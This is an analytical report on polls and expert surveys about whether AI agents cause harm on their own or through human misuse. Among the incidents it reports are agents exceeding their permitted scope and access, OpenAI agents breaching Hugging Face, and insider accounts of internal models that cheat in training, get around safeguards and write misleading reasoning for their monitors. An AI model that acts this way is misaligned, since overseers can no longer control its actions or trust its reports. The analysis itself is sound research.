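The most direct comparison is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked American adults which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI, and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

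The 19-point gap is much too large to be a product of chance. Both shares come from the same poll, and nobody could choose both answers, so the margin of error on the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the effective sample size. The effective size is smaller than the number of interviews, because weighting the answers to match the population makes a poll less precise. For a national poll in May, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) interviewed 1,316 adults by telephone and gave a margin of 3.4 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 830 people would have. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin on the gap is roughly 6 points, and the true gap probably lies between 13 and 25 points. Even an effective sample of 90 people would have been enough to rule out a tie.

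Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. But a question that forces respondents to choose one concern can show only that more Americans put misuse first, not how much more they worry about it.

Many of the people who put misuse first were also afraid of AI in general. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Since 52% put misuse first, at least a quarter of respondents must be in both groups, and the real overlap is probably much larger. However, the survival question didn't specify how the threat would arise, so some respondents may have been thinking of a person using AI to build a weapon.

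The phrase "harm to humanity" also suggests harm on a very large scale, so someone who expects agents to delete files and break into websites, but not to endanger humanity, could reasonably have chosen misuse.

### Separate questions about the same fears

*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When asked separately, even more said they worry about people using the models for harm.

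This result is consistent with Quinnipiac's 33%, because people can worry about both agents and misuse. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 worry about agents and 70 worry about misuse. If 50 of them worry about both, then 10 worry only about agents, 20 worry only about misuse, and 20 worry about neither. If a poll asked them to choose between the two, and the 50 people with both worries split 30 to 20 in favor of misuse, then 50 people would choose misuse, 30 would choose agents, and 20 would give no answer. These numbers are invented, but the totals are close to Quinnipiac's result even though 60 of the 100 people worry about agents.

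The polls also all show that misuse is the more common worry. Quoting the 33% alone would wrongly suggest that two-thirds of Americans are unconcerned about agents.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), published six days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, reports that voters worried more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. Their biggest worry about AI was the reliability of the models they use, followed by job losses. The worry about reliability overlaps with concern about autonomous harm, since an unreliable agent can make damaging errors that nobody wanted.

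Some people fear both losing their jobs to AI and being killed by it, but worry more about their jobs. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

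Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), an earlier survey of over 10,000 Americans conducted between April and August 2025, found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Explaining their distrust in their own words, they mainly said that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it maliciously, and that it is not controlled and regulated enough. The first two reasons are about error and misuse. The third could include a fear of agents acting alone, but it could just as easily be about careless companies. Few people had used an agent by then, so it isn't surprising that people did not mention agents more clearly.

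### Fear of catastrophe and the wish for control

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports on a September Politico poll of over 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were almost certain that it could. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or zero.

Landymore's headline overstates the answers, because people estimated a chance rather than describing how they felt. "Moderate" might mean 5% to one person and 50% to another. Like Quinnipiac's question about survival, this one doesn't specify whether the AI would act alone or on somebody's orders.

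Only 26% of respondents in the same poll thought AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe were a marketing stunt, a view some critics of the AI companies share.

People are less sure that AI is doing harm already. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% said a positive one. The rest were unsure or did not answer. Yet 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People could give that answer because they think agents are getting out of control or because they think companies are careless with ordinary software, so the figure does not support either view of agents. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said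 the Trump administration and Congress do not take AI's risks seriously enough.

The public agrees most widely about human control. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, held from 24 to 28 September, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. Nearly as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers.

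This is a weaker sign of fear than it looks. People can want the government to keep AI under control without believing that control is slipping, much as most people want safe drinking water without thinking theirs is poisoned. Some of the 8 in 10 may also just dislike letting machines make decisions, even machines that do exactly as they are told. When CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults in March, those who would not let AI handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using it for analysis.

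### Does AI only do what people tell it?

One university survey came fairly close to measuring support for the tool view. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 2,519 U.S. adults whether generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do" (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About 41.5% at least somewhat agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% took neither side. The tool view therefore had more supporters than opponents, but not a majority, before any of the 2026 incidents.

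The survey's wording probably made respondents slightly more likely to see AI as a tool. Before these questions, they read a description of generative AI that called it "a tool" that produces original creations based on what it has learned. An earlier description of AI in general may have had the opposite effect, since it mentioned technologies that do what they need to "without human supervision".

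People could also disagree with the statement for reasons that have little to do with independent action. In the same survey, over half of respondents had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. People don't normally tell a chatbot to make things up, so someone who had seen this might well deny that AI only does what people tell it. About 49% rejected the idea that AI invents things only when someone misuses it, and 15% accepted it. Many people evidently accept that AI can go wrong without being misused, at least by making false statements.

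In the result from this survey that seems most relevant to agents, 69.5% of respondents expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences. But unintended consequences include pollution from data centers and job losses, which people can expect without blaming an agent's choices. A smaller majority, 51.7%, also expected valuable unintended outcomes, so views were not purely negative.

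The answers about blame are harder to reconcile with the view that AI is a tool. About 65% of respondents agreed that generative AI "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions", and only 11% disagreed. Taken literally, this means holding the software itself responsible, a position almost nobody in the expert debate takes. Some respondents probably meant the company behind it, but the survey did not ask them to choose between the system, its developer and its user, so we can't tell how many.

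### Party, age and experience with AI

The gap between American political parties depends heavily on the question, as two more surveys help to show. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll for *The Economist* about how serious AI's risks are. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers 1,320 adults surveyed between 16 June and 19 July.

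| What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov, September 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | Landymore, September 2026 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over ten years | 41% | 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
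| AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 |

The largest gaps between the parties come from the latest surveys, which might mean that AI is becoming a partisan issue, but the questions differ too much to be sure. Even in September, equal shares of Harris and Trump voters were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity.

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, but in late 2024 they were more confident in it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats at that time had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Since then, President Trump has opposed slowing AI down. When people answer questions about AI, they may partly be judging the government's approach to it. That would help explain why the parties differ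 more over the pace of development than over human control.

Younger adults are more negative about AI than older ones. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% told Eom and colleagues that AI was very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those over 65. That 17-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 11 points, even though only 213 respondents were under 30.

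People who use AI more seem to be less pessimistic about it. In the Annenberg figures, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative effect, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who distrust it may avoid it. But young adults used AI more than people over 65 and still expected worse results, so lack of experience can't explain the age gap.

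Worry about jobs might explain some of this age gap. In the same survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50% of people over 65. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. If young people are mainly thinking about work when they call AI risky, their answers are weak evidence of whether they fear agents more than older people do.

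Rutgers found that 48% of daily AI users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all Americans. This is compatible with the Annenberg result, because someone can worry about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm.

### Whether the summer's incidents changed minds

Americans were uneasy about AI before they heard about the Hugging Face breach. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans had little trust in AI and were more concerned than excited about it. By late September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share Quinnipiac called little changed from March.

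Other measures moved a little more. The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster first asked the question in March. That rise could easily be chance. If the August sample was a similar size, each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin on the change about 4 points.

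Any real increase in September would also have several possible causes. A researcher had just left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. According to Reuters, 69% of respondents had followed the news about those calls. Respondents may have been reacting to the warnings more than to anything an agent had done.

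The Annenberg survey could serve as a baseline because its interviews ended two days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible for the breach. It found no significant change since the spring in how many people expected AI to harm the country. Asking the same people again would show whether their expectations have changed since those interviews. But Annenberg's questions are about AI's effects in general, so repeating them would not show whether more people now believe that agents can act on their own.

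### Attitudes to agents outside the United States

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, asked over a thousand people around the world about agents. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that about 8 in 10 preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if this makes them slower. Among people who use AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes an error.

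These answers fit either view of agents. Someone might want an agent to ask first because it could choose a harmful shortcut, or because it could book the wrong flight. Most participants also thought the builders of AI should be mainly responsible, not its users or regulators. People who see agents as tools would agree, and so would many who think agents choose their own means.

Trust varied by region. About a third of participants in Asia generally trusted AI companies, and confidence in government was lower there. Europeans tended to trust public institutions more than technology companies. People in Africa and the Middle East moderately trusted AI but strongly wanted human oversight. North Americans were optimistic about innovation but doubtful about accountability. These differences are a good reason not to assume that the American polls reflect views in other regions.

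The regional results are only a rough guide because each region had fairly few participants. The Collective Intelligence Project doesn't say in its summary how it recruited people. It also worked with an industry forum on agents, and the forum's members include Meta and PayPal, which have an interest in how the public sees these products.

### What a newspaper's readers can and cannot tell us

A self-selected sample answered the survey questions that best match the emergent-autonomy view. In May 2026 *The Epoch Times*, a conservative American newspaper, surveyed its readers by email and social media and received 1,063 responses. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026), published by California Insider, reports that 86% agreed that agents bring risks beyond those of current tools, and 76% agreed that advanced AI will develop objectives humans did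 not specify. Only about 11% believed humans can stay in control of increasingly advanced systems.

These readers chose to take part, so the usual formula for margin of error, which assumes a random sample, doesn't apply to the 86%. Using it anyway would give a margin of about 2 points and make the survey look more precise than the national polls.

It is also hard to guess how far off the result is, or in which direction. The conservative newspaper's readers who replied were more worried than we might have expected, since Republicans tend to worry less about the pace of AI than Democrats do. Many of the survey's agree-or-disagree statements described something bad about AI, and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

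The survey shows that some people already held a strong form of the emergent-autonomy view before the July breach, including the belief that AI will acquire its own aims. It can't show how common this belief is among Americans, or even among the newspaper's readers.

### The question that nobody asked

None of these polls measured whether people think the agents in use today can harm someone in a way that neither the user nor the developer requested. Quinnipiac had respondents choose which danger is worse, and its question on survival is about future systems. Politico asked what advanced AI could do. Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society now, but not about the cause of that effect. The Wisconsin question about whether AI does only what humans say is in the present tense, but it concerns chatbots and image generators more than agents, and it doesn't mention harm.

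We also can't infer the answer from people's other answers. Someone who fears extinction in 2040 may think today's agents are clumsy and harmless, while someone who dismisses the idea of extinction may have seen an agent delete a folder.

A better survey would first explain what an agent is, since about a fifth of Americans in the Annenberg survey had not used any AI in the previous month. It would then ask whether an agent available today, working on a harmless task, could damage a stranger's property or accounts without anyone asking it to. People who said yes could then choose one or more main causes, such as a user's carelessness, a developer's poor safeguards or the agent's own choice of method. Pollsters would need to ask these questions before describing any real incident, because anyone who has just read about the gym waitlist already knows that such harm can happen.

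## What AI researchers and the people who deploy agents say

AI researchers disagree about whether AI will remain a tool, but they have mostly been surveyed about future systems. People who run agents at work were asked what their agents have already done, and most say an agent has overstepped its limits, though security companies that sell protection against this paid for the main surveys.

### A survey of 111 experts

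*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to measuring the tool view and the emergent-autonomy view among experts. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety program in Cambridge. The fellows made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and roughly ten were safety researchers.

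Field based nine statements on objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several of the statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The last three columns below show each group's average rating.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
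| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Today's machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools with no goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. People generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
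| 6. We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only 37% of respondents thought future AIs will be tools without goals, while about half expected them to have drives that nobody gave them. 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve some attention.

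The safety researchers stand out, especially on whether we can always turn AI off. But all nine of their averages are exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. With a group that small, replacing one or two people could have changed the averages noticeably.

### Two clusters of belief

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" or "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Field bases this on the correlation between experts' answers to each pair of statements, which measures how closely the answers move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 in either direction and unlikely to be due to chance. Statements 4, 5 and 6 formed the tool group, and statements 7 and 9 formed the agent group.

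Views on when to build AGI followed the same pattern. People who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn AI off, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Only 7% of respondents were in that group, so the 1.8 is based on very few people.

These results show that certain beliefs tend to go together, but not that experts come in two types. Height and weight also go together, yet most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. A correlation of 0.25 is fairly weak, because one answer accounts for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other. Average ratings for the three tool statements were all close to 3, the middle of the scale, which could mean that many respondents had no firm view. Field would have better evidence for two types if respondents' combined scores clustered at the tool end and the agent end, with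 few in between.

The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Nine in ten people Field invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey, and judging by the published significance figures, each correlation is based on about 80 people.

Field's questions, like those in most of the public polls, were about advanced or future AI, which is a bigger problem for judging today's agents. The paper also dates from January 2025, before any of the incidents people now argue about.

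### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that some experts are unconcerned because they don't know the safety literature. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with different goals tend to seek the same resources) or had only heard the name. Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

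People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Of those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way around. Safety researchers probably account for part of the pattern, since they learn these terms at work and many chose the work because they were worried.

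Some of Field's results fit the ignorance explanation poorly. The strongest correlation between knowing a term and rejecting a tool statement was 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Knowing the most familiar term, "the AI alignment problem", made very little difference to any answer. The correlation between knowing a term and believing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was never above 0.09. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most of them were unfamiliar with the theory that predicts this.

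Field also tested this explanation more directly with an experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was small enough that it could be due to chance. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, we might expect a good argument to have had more effect. But a five-minute text can't replace months of reading, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest change.

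A fairer test would offer a full AI safety course to randomly chosen researchers and compare their views with those of researchers who had not taken it. For now, the ignorance explanation is possible but unproven. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) are wary of a similar explanation that scientists have often given for public mistrust of new technology, and note that social research has found it flawed. Field uses ignorance to explain too little worry rather than too much, but the same caution applies.

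### What larger surveys of researchers found

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 7.6% of those invited started the survey. Respondents were much more positive about AI than the British public. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a British government survey.

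The survey asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 4% named alignment and control, and 3% named existential risk. One respondent wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and worried instead about how people would use much less intelligent systems.

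O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers support this reading, but less strongly than the team suggests. A question about a single worry has the same weakness as a forced-choice question. The survey also took place before agents became common products, so few researchers had seen an agent do something harmful that nobody had asked for.

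An earlier survey gives a different impression because its respondents estimated probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes this 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. About half of them estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but some people gave much higher figures, which raised the average to 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize such questions for treating researchers as forecasters and hiding how uncertain they are. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news, which already exists.

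*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating misuse from autonomous harm. It reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would have catastrophic results within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

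The experts' average estimate was 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, where a person uses AI as a tool, and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The estimate for misalignment was about 17%, and it fell to 9% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts therefore saw serious dangers besides misuse. They also expected precautions to help with misalignment, as people who hold the tool view would predict.

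These percentages are rough opinions. Each expert estimated only the risks in their own area, and people who study a risk may be more likely to think it serious. The definition of catastrophe also combines very different outcomes. For example, a software failure could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

The experts agreed more about who should deal with these risks. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave users at most a moderate share, although they considered users among the most vulnerable. An expert could divide responsibility this way whether or not they believe agents can cause harm that nobody asked for.

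In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Even the July breach would not meet this strict definition, because OpenAI was able to shut its agents down.

All of these surveys came before the summer's incidents. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected its forecasts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Asking researchers about Field's nine statements again, with "today's agents" in place of "future AIs", would show much more clearly what they think of those incidents.

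### What software professionals want from agents

For *Will Agents Replace Us?*, Balic (2025) surveyed 130 people about AI agents, most of them connected with an online event on AI and coding that the technology publisher O'Reilly held in May 2025. Most respondents (73%) said humans should have the final authority over decisions. They were more divided over trading control for efficiency, with 38% willing to give up some control for a significant gain and 32% never willing to give up any.

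In Balic's results, 43% thought all parties should share responsibility when an agent makes a critical mistake, and 27% blamed the developers alone. "All parties" included the agent itself, so some of the 43% may have meant that software can bear blame. Others probably just wanted developers and users to share it. The American public's answers about holding AI responsible for its decisions are similarly ambiguous. Neither Balic's results nor the Collective Intelligence Project's show which view of agents people hold.

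Balic also used a statistical method to sort the respondents into three groups of 55, 14 and 57 people, but the groups are not a reliable guide to opinion. Balic first reduced the answers to a few underlying dimensions, and the two main ones captured only 18.57% of the variation. The text describes the third group as the one already deploying agents, but in the table, that answer belongs to the first group. Some of the answers attributed to the groups, such as a fear of agents modifying their own architecture, aren't among the options in the published questionnaire. It isn't clear exactly which options people saw, which is a reason to be careful with the main percentages too.

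The sample was self-selected, and people who attend an event about coding with AI are probably keener on agents than most programmers. Even so, only 23% said their organisation was already deploying agents. If most enthusiasts want a human to have the final say, other programmers may well want the same, but Balic's survey can't confirm it.

### How many companies say their agents have overstepped

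Several surveys have asked organisations what their agents did. In one by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), 65% of 202 technology and security leaders said that an agent had gone beyond its intended scope or authorized access. According to TechInformed, 29% reported a measurable effect on their organisation, and 36%, more than half of the 65%, reported a near miss that somebody caught before it did significant damage.

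SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) gives a higher figure, 80%, from a survey of 353 IT professionals. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security nonprofit, reports that 65% of organisations had at least one agent-related incident in the past year. In another of the alliance's surveys, 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). DIGIT reports the highest figure, 88%, from a survey by the software company Gravitee. The surveys counted different things, which probably explains much of the variation.

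| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMA | Cequence Security | 202 | Agents going beyond their scope or access, including near misses | 65% |
| SailPoint | SailPoint | 353 | Everyone who did not say their agents had never done anything unintended | 80% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Token Security | 418 | At least one incident related to an agent in a year | 65% |
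| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | Zenity | 445 | Agents exceeding their intended permissions | 53% |
| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750 | Security or privacy breaches by an agent, experienced or only suspected | 88% |

### What "out of scope" covers

SailPoint published the clearest list of what people meant by out-of-scope actions. The most common was getting into systems the agent was not supposed to use, which 39% of respondents reported. A third said an agent had accessed inappropriate data, and 31% said one had shared such data. Fewer said an agent had used the internet (26%), revealed login credentials (23%) or ordered something (16%).

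Some of these actions are much more serious than others. An agent that looks up a fact online may have broken a company rule without hurting anyone. If an outsider tricks an agent into revealing a password, that is misuse. An agent that opens the payroll system while preparing a sales report might have made an error, found a useful shortcut that nobody approved, or had permissions that were too broad. SailPoint's figures don't separate these cases, so we can't tell how many were autonomous harm.

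The Cloud Security Alliance's category of incidents "related to" agents is even wider, since it could include a thief using an agent's stolen password. The reported consequences included exposed data (61%), disrupted operations (43%) and financial losses (35%). Claw Times adds that 41% reported unintended actions in business processes, the closest item to autonomous harm. The alliance says that every reported incident had a material effect, whereas EMA found that near misses outnumbered harmful incidents, so the two surveys probably counted quite different events.

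None of these surveys included a question about whether an agent had harmed somebody outside the organisation. EMA's survey offers a small hint that this may happen, since seven of the 202 organisations most often learned of agents acting out of scope from a customer or partner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

Companies may also not know what their agents have done. Only 52% of SailPoint's respondents said they could track all the data their agents used or shared. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's (*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026)). Companies could have missed some incidents or blamed agents for things employees did, so the true number of incidents could be higher or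 lower than they report.

Even an accurate share of companies would not tell us how often an agent oversteps. The chance that a company sees at least one such event is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that an agent oversteps on any one task and n is the number of tasks. This assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose an agent oversteps once in every 100,000 tasks, and a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a year. The company then has about a 63% chance of at least one event, which is close to the 65% that EMA and the Cloud Security Alliance found. These inputs are invented, and the real rate could be far higher. The example only shows that a frightening share of companies is compatible with agents that rarely overstep.

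### What the sponsors gain

Each sponsor in the table had a commercial reason to want a high figure. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* ends by advertising a platform that protects companies from "rogue agents". SailPoint concludes that companies need specialized software to manage agents' identities and access, which it sells. Token Security and Zenity each paid for its survey and helped write the questions, although Cloud Security Alliance staff analysed the answers.

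The results could be misleading even if every answer was honest. SailPoint asked what agents had done "beyond its intended scope", which assumes they had done something, and respondents had to choose a separate option to say they hadn't. SailPoint got the 80% by subtracting the 20% who chose that option. There was no option for people who didn't know, so some of them may have been counted in the 80%. SailPoint also found that only 82% of the companies used agents at all. If it put the question only to those companies, the 80% is about 66% of everyone surveyed. In its conclusion, SailPoint called the "unintended" actions "unauthorized", which sounds considerably worse.

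SailPoint's best-known figure has a similar problem. CFO Dive began its story by reporting that 96% of IT professionals see agents as a growing security threat. But only 66% of respondents said agents are a growing risk. The 96% also includes the 30% who chose "No, but they will be in the future".

Zenity's chief executive said that agents routinely exceed their permissions at nine in ten organisations, but the headline figure in the survey his company commissioned was 53%. He apparently based his claim on the fact that only 8% of respondents said this never happened. The remaining 39% must have given some other answer, and counting them all as violations makes the problem look much bigger.

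These surveys are still useful, especially as evidence about precautions. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% actually limited agents to that minimum. So at least 61% were confident without taking this basic step. Only about a third checked whether an agent had permission at the moment it acted, and more than half needed hours and manual work to contain an agent that had overstepped.

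This supports the tool view, because many companies had skipped a precaution that engineers have known about for decades. We could test this further by comparing how often agents overstep at companies that limit access and at companies that don't. If the rates were the same, poor configuration would be a weaker explanation.

Security agencies, which have nothing to sell, are also worried. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* describes the May guidance from the agencies of Australia and four allies. They urged organisations to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks and to consider other ways of automating work. Their advice is better evidence that the risk is real than any vendor's percentage, but it doesn't measure how common the incidents are.

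### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear

People who work with the most capable models have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

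The sources gave two main reasons. One is that more capable models get better at cheating in training, including by getting around safeguards. The other is that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, and some hide it entirely or write a misleading version for the people and programs that monitor them. If so, the situation has worsened since July, when the Hugging Face agents wrote fairly openly about what they were doing.

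Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and researchers feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Someone who thinks agents are tools could make the same complaints, because they are about human decisions.

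The report doesn't show how common these fears are. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but some work outside the companies, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. An anonymous survey of everyone at both companies would show how widespread the fears are.

Some insiders have said similar things under their own names. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, wrote in September that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. It also quotes a researcher named Marks, who said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers have no reliable way to align their models, only methods that nudge them towards better behavior. Mills notes that Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming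 too fast to keep safe.

Klonick's point that alarming statements can double as advertising applies here too, since a model that is too powerful to release sounds impressive. But a long delay would cost money for the companies and any employees who own shares in them. Advertising is also an unlikely motive for staff who want to stop training altogether.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged the concerns in their replies to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Neither company said what result would lead it to stop.

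Anthropic also told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but was using it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. OpenAI had never released the main model in the attack on Hugging Face either.

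## Whether fear of autonomous agents drives support for regulation

Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and polls since then show at most a small rise in support. Fear of agents acting on their own probably leads some people to want rules. But no survey has separated this fear from other worries about AI, and most people would probably want regulation even without it.

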